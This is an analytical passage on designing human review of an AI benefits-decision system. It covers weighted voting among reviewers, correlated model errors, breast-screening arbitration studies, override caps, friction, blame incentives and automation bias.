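If one colleague isn't enough, the agency could ask for several. There is an old result about how many it needs. In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), the economists Nitzan and Paroush looked for the best way to combine the votes of people who share a goal but differ in ability. A later paper, *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, states the answer and also credits Grofman and colleagues. If people vote independently on two options, the best rule is a weighted majority, and each voter's weight is proportional to the logarithm of the odds that they are right:

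w = ln(p/(1 − p)).

The system's odds of being right are 9 to 1, which gives it a weight of 2.20. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time has odds of 7 to 3 and a weight of 0.85. Two such reviewers have a combined weight of 1.69, less than the system's, and three have 2.54, more than the system's. With two reviewers, the best way to combine the three votes is therefore to follow the system every time, which *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* calls the "expert rule".

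The odds that the system is wrong start at 1 to 9, and each independent rejection multiplies them by 7/3. After two rejections the odds are about 0.6 to 1, or a 38% chance that the system is wrong. After three they are 1.4 to 1, or 59%.

| Rejections required | Errors corrected | Good decisions reversed | Chance that the system is wrong | Final accuracy | Extra readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
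| One | 7.0 | 27.0 | 21% | 70.0% | 0 |
| Two | 4.9 | 8.1 | 38% | 86.8% | 34 |
| Three | 3.4 | 2.4 | 59% | 91.0% | 47 |
| Four | 2.4 | 0.7 | 77% | 91.7% | 53 |

The table assumes that the agency stops as soon as one reviewer sides with the system. Requiring three rejections adds 47 readings to the caseworker's hundred and gets one more claim right. A fourth reviewer adds less than one more correct decision, and a fifth would make the results slightly worse.

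These sums treat both mistakes as equally bad. If they aren't, the agency adds ln(r) to the weight in favour of overturning the decision. When r is 5, this adds 1.61 and brings the weight of a single rejection to 2.46, which is enough to outweigh the system. A colleague who disagrees still cancels the caseworker's vote, which is why confirmation reduced the harm a little in the one-way example even though the caseworker's rejection alone would have outweighed the system.

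If an agency's system reports a reliable confidence level for each decision, the agency can give each decision its own weight. A refusal made with 60% confidence has a weight of 0.41, so one reviewer who is right 70% of the time should be able to overturn it. At 99% confidence the weight is 4.60, and overturning the refusal would take six such reviewers. Paying six people to reread a claim would not be sensible, so in practice the agency would let such decisions stand unless the reviewer had a fact the system lacked.

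The rule needs an accuracy estimate for each reviewer. These estimates were noisy even in the bail study, so weighting caseworkers individually is probably too ambitious, but weighting them by two or three staff grades might be manageable.

### When the judges make the same mistakes

The log-odds rule counts each vote as separate evidence. But if two caseworkers make the same mistake because of a misleading tax record, their two rejections provide little more evidence than one.

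The 71% and 47% figures show roughly how much this matters. If the confirmer behaves like the tie-breakers in Berger and colleagues' datasets, he supports the caseworker on 3.3 of the system's errors and 7.8 of its good decisions. Accuracy is then 85.5%, and overrides are worthwhile only if r is above 2.4. If another colleague with the same rates also had to agree, accuracy would be 89.3%, so the three-rejection rule would no longer beat the system. That colleague's rates would probably be worse, because either the system or both earlier reviewers have already misjudged every claim that reaches him.

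In five of the six datasets in the companion paper, Berger and colleagues found that people's decisions agreed more closely with other people's than with the machine's, after correcting for chance agreement. They also showed mathematically that when people's decisions are highly correlated with each other and with the machine's, the tree can't beat both the machine and a human vote.

AI models also share many mistakes, so a second AI may not offer a fresh view. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected from guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Progress in AI may therefore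 not solve the problem.

Newer results are similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the overlap. He asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

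k/(1 + (k − 1)φ).

The correlation on the main dataset was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models of this kind could never raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise found that ten models were worth about 3.5 independent votes, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not get rid of the shared errors.

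A second AI may still be useful as a confirmer. Those studies had models vote on everything, whereas here the second model reads only the 34 claims that a person has rejected. Suppose it is also right 90% of the time and its errors have a correlation of 0.39 with the system's. It would then be wrong on about 45% of the claims the system got wrong but only 6% of those it got right. Accuracy on the hundred claims would be 92.2%, compared with 93.6% for a model with independent errors.

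More overlap between the two models would shrink the gain further, but wouldn't cause a loss as long as the models were equally accurate and the caseworker's errors were unrelated to theirs. If the second model copied the system perfectly, it would never support a rejection, and accuracy would stay at 90%. But a colleague who copied the caseworker perfectly would support all of her rejections, and accuracy would fall to 70%. An agency with weak reviewers should therefore worry more about a confirmer that makes the same mistakes as the reviewer than about one that makes the same mistakes as the system.

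The second AI should decide before it sees the system's answer. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a model is more likely to adopt a wrong answer from outside if that answer is close to what the model was already inclined to say. If the second AI sees the system's refusal first, the errors the two models share will do more damage than their independent answers would suggest.

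Letting a second AI block the caseworker's rejection also creates a political difficulty, because no person can then overturn a decision that both AIs support. An agency that has promised claimants that a person can overrule the system would need to give the caseworker somewhere else to take the case.

### Arbitration in breast screening

Hospitals already use second judgements on a large scale. In the UK, two people read each mammogram. Depending on the local rules, a panel arbitrates either when they disagree or whenever either reader wants to recall the woman for more tests. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) studied what would happen if an AI from Google replaced one of the two readers.

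The researchers took past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London screening centres and left out those the AI couldn't process and a few with poor records. They had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate 8,732 cases. They already knew which women had developed cancer over the next three years or so, including cancers nobody had spotted at the time. The study did not affect the women's treatment. Several of the researchers work for Google.

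After arbitration, screening with the AI gave similar results to screening with two human readers. It found 49.2% of all the cancers, compared with 48.0%, and correctly cleared 96.8% of the women without cancer, compared with 96.5%. Detection rates were low because the follow-up was long and many of the cancers appeared only later. Ordinary readings fell by 46%, but arbitrations rose by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other. Assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, total reading time fell by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second.

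An agency that adds confirmation should account for the work of resolving disagreements, not just the readings it saves. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that simulations from past data may underestimate this work, because the amount depends on how often people and the AI disagree in practice.

The arbitrators caught 74% of the AI's false alarms, overruling it on 2,307 of the 3,124 arbitrated women it had flagged who did not have cancer. They also overruled it on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Override precision was therefore 96%, but by the break-even rule, those overrides did more good than harm only if missing a chance to find a cancer is less than about 25 times as bad as an unnecessary recall, and many women would probably say it is worse than that.

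Most of the 93 were cancers that doctors found only later, between screening rounds or at the next one. A more accurate system can help most in these cases. Before arbitration, either the AI or the first human reader had flagged about a third of such cancers. After arbitration, only about 8% were still flagged, not much more than the roughly 6% flagged by two human readers. The second judgement removed nearly all of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early.

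Some of these overrides may have been more reasonable than they look. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the women, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of them. A recall based on the wrong spot might not have led doctors to the tumour.

Private information may have misled the arbitrators too, because they could compare a woman's mammogram with her earlier ones and the AI could not. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with about half of all the cases that went to arbitration with the AI. Warren and colleagues suggest that readers may have seen no change since the last mammogram and decided that the AI was wrong. This isn't a reason to hide earlier images, since they may also have helped the arbitrators reject many of the false alarms.

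The arbitrators could also see which opinion came from the AI, and most said afterwards that they only "somewhat trusted" it. The ScreenTrustCAD trial suggests that such distrust can be a mistake. *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that the trial's consensus panel recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by a single radiologist but only 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone. Yet 22% of the recalled women in the AI group had cancer, compared with 3.4% in the radiologist group.

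Part of that gap may exist because the panel was choosier about the AI's flags and recalled only the most obvious ones. But about 1 in 100 of all the AI's flags led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 1 in 200 for a single radiologist, so the panel was harder on the source that was right more often. An agency could avoid this by hiding which answer came from the system, although that is difficult if the confirmer knows that every case he sees is an objection to the system's answer.

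Breast screening is an imperfect comparison for the benefits agency, because its arbitrators are trained specialists and may be as good as the AI on many images. Confirmers in a benefits office would probably do worse.

### Confirmation after reconsideration

An agency can also combine confirmation with reconsideration by sending a rejected decision back to the system and, if the system repeats it, letting a colleague decide. At the earlier reversal rates of 60% for wrong decisions and 10% for right ones, the system changes 6.9 of the 34 rejected decisions and repeats the other 27.1. If those repeated decisions stand, accuracy is 91.5%. Only 2.8 of them are wrong, so a colleague who reviews them raises accuracy only if he is right about 90% of the time, roughly as often as the system. If he is right 70% of the time, accuracy falls to 86.2%.

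The colleague does more good by reading the decisions that the system has changed. The new decision is right in 4.2 of those 6.9 cases and wrong in 2.7, so he needs to be right only 61% of the time to avoid lowering accuracy. If he is right 70% of the time, accuracy reaches 92.1%. The agency would get the same result if he confirmed each objection before the claim went back, but he would then read 34 files instead of 7.

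| Procedure | Final accuracy | Files the colleague reads |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration only | 91.5% | 0 |
| Reconsideration, then the colleague reviews repeated decisions | 86.2% | 27 |
| Reconsideration, then the colleague reviews changed decisions | 92.1% | 7 |
| The colleague confirms the objection, then reconsideration | 92.1% | 34 |

The gain from having a colleague review changed decisions is small and depends on his errors being independent. At the 71% and 47% rates, accuracy would be 91.2%, slightly worse than with reconsideration alone. The check is worth more when the system reverses too many of its right decisions. If it reverses 30% of them instead of 10%, accuracy with reconsideration alone falls to 86.1%, and the colleague's check raises it to 90.5%, or 89.6% at the less favourable rates.

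The advice is different if one mistake is much worse than the other. In the one-way example, reconsideration cut the total harm to 22.5. The colleague should then read the refusals the system repeats, because finding one wrongful refusal makes up for several wrongful payments. He would read about 11 files, and the total harm would fall to 19.5. The agency should let the system's changes from refusal to approval stand without asking him, since he would block too many correct ones.

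## Limiting overrides and asking for reasons

Having a colleague check every objection takes a lot of staff time. An agency can instead try to make the caseworker more selective, by capping the number of decisions she may override or by making each override take more effort. According to Green, both laypeople and public servants tend to override algorithms in ways that make outcomes worse. Fewer overrides should therefore do less damage, but the agency benefits from allowing them only if the remaining ones are better chosen.

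### Override budgets

An override budget is a cap on how many decisions a reviewer may override in a batch or a period. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tested one at a Chinese retailer with more than 59,000 smart vending machines, where an AI system decides how much of each product to restock. They randomly assigned 553 workers to one of three rules: no overrides, unlimited overrides, or at most two downward overrides (cuts to the amount the system had ordered) per machine.

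Unrestricted overrides reduced inventory by 1.95%, which saves money, but also reduced sales by 1.19%. With the limit, overrides reduced inventory by 1.28%, about two-thirds as much, without reducing sales.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to workers using their overrides on more suitable products when they had only two. Because a limit would also reduce the damage from careless overrides by making them less frequent, they checked this explanation by estimating the effect of an override only in cases where the rule changed whether a worker made it. The gains were largest for experienced workers, for products whose sales were still growing and for products that carried high incentives.

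Which objections the caseworker acts on matters just as much for the hundred claims. Of her 34 objections, 8 rest on a missing fact. She is right about 5 of those, but only 2 of the other 26. The table shows what happens if the agency caps her overrides and she either picks among her objections at random or starts with those that rest on a missing fact.

| Overrides allowed | Accuracy if she picks at random | Accuracy if she starts with missing facts |
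|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 4 | 87.6% | 91.0% |
| 8 | 85.3% | 92.0% |
| 16 | 80.6% | 85.2% |
| 34 | 70.0% | 70.0% |

If the reviewer picks at random from her objections, the best cap on overrides is zero. If she can rank them, the agency should set the cap at the point where one more override would do more harm than good on average. Her top 8 objections are correct 63% of the time and the rest 8% of the time, so the best cap is about 8 as long as leaving a wrong decision in place is between 0.6 and 12 times as bad as overturning a correct one.

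This gives the same result as a rule that she may object only on the ground of a missing fact, but nobody has to define the grounds in advance. But errors don't arrive evenly. Suppose a reviewer spots every error and never objects to a correct decision. If she may override one claim in each batch of ten, about a quarter of her batches will contain two or more errors, and the cap will leave 35% of errors uncorrected. If she may override ten in each batch of a hundred, it will leave 12% uncorrected. Budgets should therefore cover large batches. Even a large batch doesn't help if the system starts applying last year's income limit and gets sixty claims wrong at once, so the agency needs a way to lift the cap when many objections have the same cause.

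### Letting software choose which overrides to block

Under a cap, the reviewer still chooses which decisions to override. The fashion retailer Zalando tried having software make that choice. Its algorithm sets weekly discounts for each product in each country, and managers who specialise in one part of the range can deepen them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ranked the managers' changes by comparing the company's forecast profit margins for the manager's price and the algorithm's price.

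In their first experiment, which lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products, the researchers blocked the worst-ranked half of the managers' interventions for randomly chosen groups of products, without the managers' knowledge. Blocking raised profit by 237%, even though sales fell by 65%. The percentage probably reflects a very low starting profit as much as a large gain, since some of the products were losing money at the managers' prices.

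The second experiment covered the whole range of 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every intervention in the treatment group. For the products on which managers had intervened, revenue fell by 38% and profit did not change significantly. Blocking the better-ranked half of the interventions reduced profit, while blocking the worse half seemed to raise it, though this time the effect wasn't statistically significant. The ranking evidently helped predict which interventions would be profitable, but the size of the gain is less certain than the first experiment suggests.

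The managers struggled partly because they set one discount for every country, whereas the algorithm varied it. Their successes are harder to interpret, but Huelden and colleagues think they came from cases where safety limits, such as a maximum weekly price change, had constrained the algorithm. The managers could exceed those limits, and according to the forecast, doing so was worthwhile.

Zalando's filter is therefore a poor model for a benefits agency. A system that screened objections using its own estimates would tend to block an objection based on a landlord's letter that was missing from the file. The agency could avoid this by adding the letter to the file before the objection is screened, or by training the filter on audits of past overrides instead of the system's own estimates.

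A filter can also target overrides that reflect a known human error. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines staff who adjust an automated system's orders for perishable food. They cut the proposed order about 21% of the time if the product had run out in the past week, and 15% of the time otherwise. They probably cut more often after a stockout because they mistake sales before the shelf emptied for total demand, overlooking customers who found none left. In simulations, blocking these cuts prevented some later stockouts but slightly increased inventory. Benefits caseworkers who never hear again from the people they refused may make a similar mistake.

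An older field experiment suggests varying the limit by type of case. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that merchants at a car-parts retailer reduced profitability by 5.77% when they overrode a data-driven tool. But their overrides raised profitability on growth-stage products and lowered it on mature and declining ones. Growth-stage products also did best in the vending experiment. A plausible reason is that the software has little sales history to learn from for these products, so people's knowledge counts for more. For a benefits agency, the nearest equivalent might be claims under a rule that changed last month.

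### What a cap means for somebody with a right to the decision

Retailers care about total results, so if the vending company's two-override limit leaves too many bottles of green tea in one machine, a better choice in another machine can make up for it. But a family that qualifies for housing support gains nothing from accurate decisions about other people. If the caseworker has used all her overrides and then finds a refusal she can prove is wrong, the cap requires her to let it stand.

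Retailers also find out within days what sold, and they can measure both kinds of mistake in money. The experiments therefore support the idea that limiting the number of overrides can help people choose them better, but they can't show that it is acceptable for an agency to leave known errors in place to improve its average results.

There is a further unfairness in how a sensible reviewer would spend a budget. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out the best policy mathematically. Write V(n, k) for the expected value of having k overrides left with n decisions to go. With n decisions left, including the present one, the reviewer should use an override only if the gain is at least

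V(n − 1, k) − V(n − 1, k − 1),

which is the value of keeping that override for later.

Suppose the caseworker has one override left. Half of the claims need no correction. For the others, the value of a correction to the family follows an exponential distribution with a mean of £200, so many are small and a few are large. On the last claim, she should correct any error. On the second-to-last, she should use the override only if the correction is worth at least £100, because that is what she can expect to gain by waiting. The threshold is £161 with three claims left and £205 with four. She would therefore correct a refusal that costs a family £150 if the claim is second to last, but not if it is third to last.

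Pokharel and colleagues prove that multiplying every gain by ten wouldn't change how often the reviewer should override. The rate depends instead on the shape of the distribution of gains. If she can override only one of two decisions, she should override the first about 32% of the time in one of their examples, where gains don't vary much, and about 20% of the time in another, where a few gains are enormous. The rate is lower in the second example because it makes sense to save the override when the next file might contain a disaster.

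Their reviewer always knows exactly what an override would gain, which a real caseworker doesn't. They expect the rule could keep the same form if the reviewer had only an estimate. For a reviewer who is usually wrong when she disagrees with the system, that estimate has to account for the harm of overturning a correct decision.

They also looked at records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, where caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. The caseworkers had no algorithm or formal cap, so the researchers inferred the usual rule from past placements and counted departures from it. When more households than usual had recently left transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to go against the rule by sending a household to a shelter. The odds were about 19% lower for every four or so extra exits in the previous week. Departures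 from the rule were also more common on Mondays and in October, when the federal financial year starts. The researchers note that staffing and the mix of cases could explain this calendar pattern.

Transitional housing in St. Louis was scarce. A benefits agency that caps corrections creates an unnecessary scarcity, because correcting one wrongful refusal doesn't use up anything another family needs.

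It is better to cap only the overrides that take effect at once. Correcting an error that a document proves shouldn't count towards the cap. Once the caseworker reaches the cap, her remaining objections go back to the system for reconsideration. In the running example, she uses her 8 overrides on the missing facts and the other 26 objections go back. If the system reverses 60% of its wrong decisions and 10% of its correct ones, as before, it corrects 1.2 more errors and makes 2.4 new ones. Accuracy ends at 90.8% instead of 92%, but no claimant's case depends on how many overrides the caseworker has left. If all 26 objections were to refusals, and a wrongful refusal were five times as bad as a wrongful payment, sending them back would do more good than harm.

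### Override rights that depend on a track record

Zhao and colleagues estimated in a simulation that personalising their limit would raise the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%. Although the result is only simulated, it supports giving more freedom to people who use it well.

Banks already have to keep the records such a scheme would need. A bank may use its own statistical model to grade borrowers by how likely they are to default, and the grade affects how much capital the bank must hold. The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013), lets staff override these grades. As the text stood in UK law in January 2024, Article 172(3) requires a bank to write down in advance when human judgement may override the model and who may approve it. The bank must record each override and the person responsible. It must also analyse how the loans with overridden grades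 turned out, including the results of each person's overrides.

Under European Banking Authority guidelines, staff can override either a model's inputs or its output (Better Regulation, *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters*, 2017). A caseworker overrides an input when she tells the system that £3,100 of a claimant's income was arrears and lets it do the calculation, and she overrides the output when she grants the claim herself. An agency can reasonably let most caseworkers correct inputs and reserve output overrides for those with a good record, since correcting an input requires being right about one fact rather than the whole claim.

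Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement* recommends that banks also compare the model's performance before and after overrides, and act if overrides make its predictions significantly worse. Banks should monitor how often overrides happen in each segment of the portfolio and improve the model if the number is high. A strict cap would hide that warning sign, so an agency that caps overrides should also log the objections caseworkers would have made without the cap.

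These rules do not require a bank to withdraw the right to override from somebody who uses it badly. The evidence may not support doing so, because one person's record is short and noisy. Suppose an agency wants at least 40% of a caseworker's overrides to be right, and she has been right on 9 out of 20, or 45%. The office average is 21%. If the agency gives that average the weight of 40 overrides, a simple form of the shrinkage used in the bail study, its estimate for her is 29%. She would need a record of about 150 overrides at 45% to bring the estimate up to 40%. With a cap of 8 overrides per hundred claims, that would take 1,900 claims.

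The bank rules also have the selection problem from the bail study. If an officer downgrades a borrower and the bank refuses the loan, nobody finds out whether the borrower would have repaid, so the repayment record covers only overrides that led to a loan.

If an agency ranks caseworkers by the share of their overrides that are right, the safest way to do well is to override almost nothing. When a wrongful refusal counts as a loss of 5 units and a wrongful payment as a loss of 1, a caseworker who overturns 2 refusals and is right both times has a perfect score and has gained the agency 10 units. A colleague who overturns 10 and is right on 6 scores 60% but has gained it 26 units. The total gain is a fairer basis for extending override rights.

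An agency should judge reviewers by measured results, where it can get them, rather than by seniority. Experienced workers gained the most in the vending experiment, but the bail judges who overrode well had no more years on the bench than the other judges.

### Making overrides more trouble

A cap limits the number of overrides directly. Friction, such as an extra form or a phone call, makes each override take more effort. If the reviewer will make that effort only for her strongest objections, she will drop the weak ones. Unlike a cap, friction lets overrides increase in a week when the system makes many mistakes.

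A hospital trial from 2006–07 shows that making alerts harder to override can greatly reduce overrides. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania studied computer alerts that warn clinicians about prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen its effect. Clinicians routinely dismiss such alerts. The researchers gave some clinicians a "nearly hard stop", which they could override only by taking extra steps, usually calling the pharmacy. Penn Medicine reports that clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group.

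The hospital's ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, though none came to harm. Across the 194 alerts in the hard-stop group, the stop led clinicians to drop about 85 more orders than they otherwise would have, so there was about one delayed treatment for every 21 extra dropped orders. Whether the delays were justified depends on how many dangerous bleeds the stop prevented, but the trial measured success by whether clinicians dropped the order rather than by bleeds prevented.

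The four delays show that friction filters overrides by how much effort the reviewer can spare rather than by how likely she is to be right. A clinician may give up on a correct override because the patient needs urgent care. A caseworker with a long queue will drop sound objections that a colleague with a short queue would have pursued.

In urgent cases, the override can take effect at once, and the reviewer can explain it by the end of the day or answer a colleague's questions about it afterwards. She still has to account for a careless override, but nobody waits for a drug or a rent payment while she does. This works only for actions that people can undo.

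### Reasons for rejecting but not for accepting

Many agencies make overrides harder, without thinking of it that way, by asking reviewers for reasons only when they disagree with the system. The UK Home Office has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) that recommends immigration actions to its staff. According to the immigration-law website EIN, which cites the *Guardian*'s reporting on training documents, officials who reject a recommendation must write an explanation and tick boxes giving reasons, but they don't have to explain accepting one.

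The campaign group Privacy International adds that officials can change a rejection for longer than they can change an acceptance. It asks what would stop staff with heavy backlogs and demanding targets from approving whatever the tool recommends. But the Home Office told the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that a member of staff considers every recommendation, that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting, and that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool.

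In August 2025, Privacy International asked the regulator to intervene, in its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*. The group quotes lawyers for people in immigration detention, who say that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without recording any reasons. This evidence doesn't show how often officials accept the recommendations, or how often they are right to do so. But IPIC's design gives them a motive to accept, even if nobody sets a target.

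Requiring reasons for overrides can give reviewers a strong motive to accept the system's decisions. Suppose a caseworker has four minutes for each of a hundred claims, or 400 minutes in total. If she rejects the system's decision on 34 of them and each rejection needs a ten-minute explanation, she needs another 340 minutes. If she is unsure about those 34 and accepts the system's decisions instead, she can finish in 400 minutes rather than 740.

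Requiring reasons only for overrides makes it quicker for a reviewer to accept the system's decision than to reject it. If she is usually wrong when she disagrees, this may raise accuracy by reducing overrides, as a cap does. But her acceptances become useless as evidence, because nobody can tell which decisions she checked. The agency would also be telling claimants that a person had reviewed their cases while giving her an incentive not to look closely. If it wants fewer overrides, a stated cap is more honest, and the agency can measure its effects.

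Dropping the requirement to explain rejections isn't a good answer either, because without a stated objection the system has no basis for reconsidering and a colleague has nothing to check. The agency can instead ask for something equally demanding when she accepts. For example, it could require her to name the document that settled each claim. At one minute per file, that adds 100 minutes to the hundred claims, whichever way she decides.

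Requiring reasons for acceptances as well as overrides has a weakness. After a few days, "income records support refusal" will appear on every accepted file, and a language model can write more elaborate versions with little effort from the caseworker. The agency can make this harder by drawing 10 of the hundred files at random and asking her for a full explanation of each, without the computer's help. She learns which files were drawn only after she has decided, so she can't avoid the work by accepting. The explanations take 100 minutes in all, and 10 is few enough for someone to read properly. This is inferred from the incentives, not a trial, so an agency that tries sampling should compare override rates and audited accuracy before and after.

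Officials should also have at least as long to change an acceptance as to change a rejection. An official who realises she was wrong to accept a recommendation to detain somebody has a stronger case for extra time than one who realises she was wrong to reject it.

### Blame for overriding and being wrong

Even if overriding the system takes the same effort as accepting its decision, it may be riskier for the reviewer. If she overrides a correct decision, the mistake is hers, and the log shows that the system was right. If she accepts a wrong one, she can point out that she followed the system, and she shares the blame with the agency, the vendor and the people who approved the purchase. In a lawsuit, a hospital's records might show that a doctor dismissed a correct warning, but they would contain much less evidence against a doctor who followed a mistaken one.

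The effect on her decisions is easy to calculate. Write a for the personal cost she expects from a wrong override, b for the personal cost she expects from a wrong acceptance, and p for the chance that the system is wrong in this case. If she wants to protect herself, she will override only when

p > a/(a + b).

Under the break-even rule, the agency wants her to override when p is above 1/(1 + r), so her threshold matches the agency's only if b/a equals r. When r is 5, the agency wants her to overturn any refusal with more than a 17% chance of being wrong. If she expects five times as much blame for a wrong override as for a wrong acceptance, she'll wait until she is 83% sure. Her objections about missing facts are her most valuable contribution, but she won't raise them because they are right 63% of the time, which is below her threshold.

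Audits can create this imbalance by accident, because a and b depend on the chance of getting caught as well as on the penalty. The bank rules require an analysis of each person's overrides but not of the model grades that person accepted. Suppose a benefits agency adopts a similar policy and audits every override but only one in twenty acceptances. Even if it penalizes every mistake it finds equally, the caseworker's threshold is 95%. The agency would have to punish a missed error a hundred times as severely as a wrong override to bring the threshold back down to 17%. That would be unreasonable, so the agency should audit more acceptances instead.

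Fear of blame may also lead reviewers to override the wrong cases. In earlier work on the same St. Louis records, Pokharel and colleagues found that caseworkers used their discretion more for households with less severe needs. They suggest that departing from the rule attracts less professional scrutiny in such cases, though the data can't confirm that this was the caseworkers' motive. If they are right, a reviewer who fears blame and has a limited number of overrides would use them where they matter least and leave the most serious errors uncorrected.

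Reviewers can also feel pressure to override. After a newspaper reports that an agency evicted a family because of a computer error, a caseworker may fear accepting a wrong decision far more than overriding a correct one. She will then overturn refusals on very weak grounds until the publicity fades. Productivity targets usually push her back towards accepting the system's decisions.

An agency can reduce these pressures by taking responsibility for any override that followed its rules, even if the override turns out to be wrong. It can still hold the caseworker to account for what she controls, such as whether she read the employer's letter, recorded the objection accurately and stayed within her authority. It should apply the same standard when she accepts the system's decisions, so she would have to explain accepting forty refusals in ten minutes.

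## What to show a reviewer who knows less than the system

An agency can hold a caseworker accountable for reading the employer's letter only if it shows her the letter. The other information on her screen, and the order in which it appears, affect which decisions she challenges and whether those are the ones the system got wrong.

### Judging before or after seeing the system's answer

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, the 2023 study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues that the EDPS cites, shows how strongly an AI's suggestion can influence a radiologist. The first 10 suggestions that the radiologists saw were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the suggestion was wrong. It fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately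 experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. The three groups were within 3 points when the suggestions were correct, so experience mainly helped people resist bad advice. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong 30% of the time, so drops this large may not occur with a real system.

A smaller study with nine readers, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a similar pattern. On scans where the AI had falsely flagged an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way.

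Hiding the system's answer from a weak reviewer has a drawback, though, because the people AI misleads most may also be those it helps most. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased lists removed much of the benefit.

These studies compare people with and without AI advice, or with good and bad advice. They don't show what happens if people commit to an answer first. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, clinicians first diagnosed 15 images of skin lesions without AI, then again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time with its explanation. The data show what changed at each stage, but everyone went through the stages in the same order, so the results can't separate the effect of judging first from the effect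 of looking again.

If the caseworker commits to a verdict before seeing the system's, she may defend it, and she is usually wrong when she disagrees with the system. If she sees the refusal first, she may never notice the arrears. Before showing her the refusal, the agency could instead have her answer a factual question, such as "Was the £3,100 in March regular income?"

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* provides some support for this. In this simulation, trainee radiologists read breast images alongside risk estimates from a language model. Wrong estimates made their classification of the images slightly worse, by an amount that could be chance, but made their decisions about patient management significantly worse. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate.

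If caseworkers behave like these trainees, one might correctly record that the £3,100 was arrears and still accept the refusal. The software should therefore recalculate the award from her answers and show her the result next to the original decision.

Answering questions first takes time. If the questions add a minute to each of the hundred claims, and she spends another three minutes on each of 20 claims where her answers differ from the system's inputs, the total rises from 400 minutes to 560, or by 40%. An agency that can't spare the time could ask the questions first only on the types of claim where a trial has shown that her overrides help, and on a random tenth of the others.

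The random tenth would also give her some practice at working without the answer. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research in which direct answers from an AI led people to rely on it more over time. When it later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at spotting even obvious errors.

### Explanations

Explanations may not help a reviewer catch more of a system's mistakes, though designers often hope they will. Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues tested this with an AI system that had processed 134,436 biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants then read biographies and decided whether to override the predictions. Some explanations highlighted relevant words such as "research", while others highlighted gendered words such as "she". Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override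 AI?* reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others.

A caseworker who sees that the system used a claimant's postcode might overturn a refusal the system would have made without it. She should report her suspicion that the postcode affected the decision, but someone who can compare many claims is better placed to test it.

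Other explanations make people object less. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and some saw recommendations with written rationales. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with the AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendation than those working alone, especially when it was to reject. Compared with recommendations alone, adding rationales increased compliance but did not improve decisions.

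Accounts of the experiment differ on whether people with rationales did better than people with no AI. According to the 2025 abstract, both AI groups did better than the group without AI. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the researchers as finding that AI recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. She also reports that the rationales led evaluators to reject substantially more proposals that an expert panel thought should advance. According to the researchers, the rationales discouraged good overrides by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

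At a benefits agency, a well-written rationale might discourage the caseworker from objecting to refusals, where her objections are most useful.
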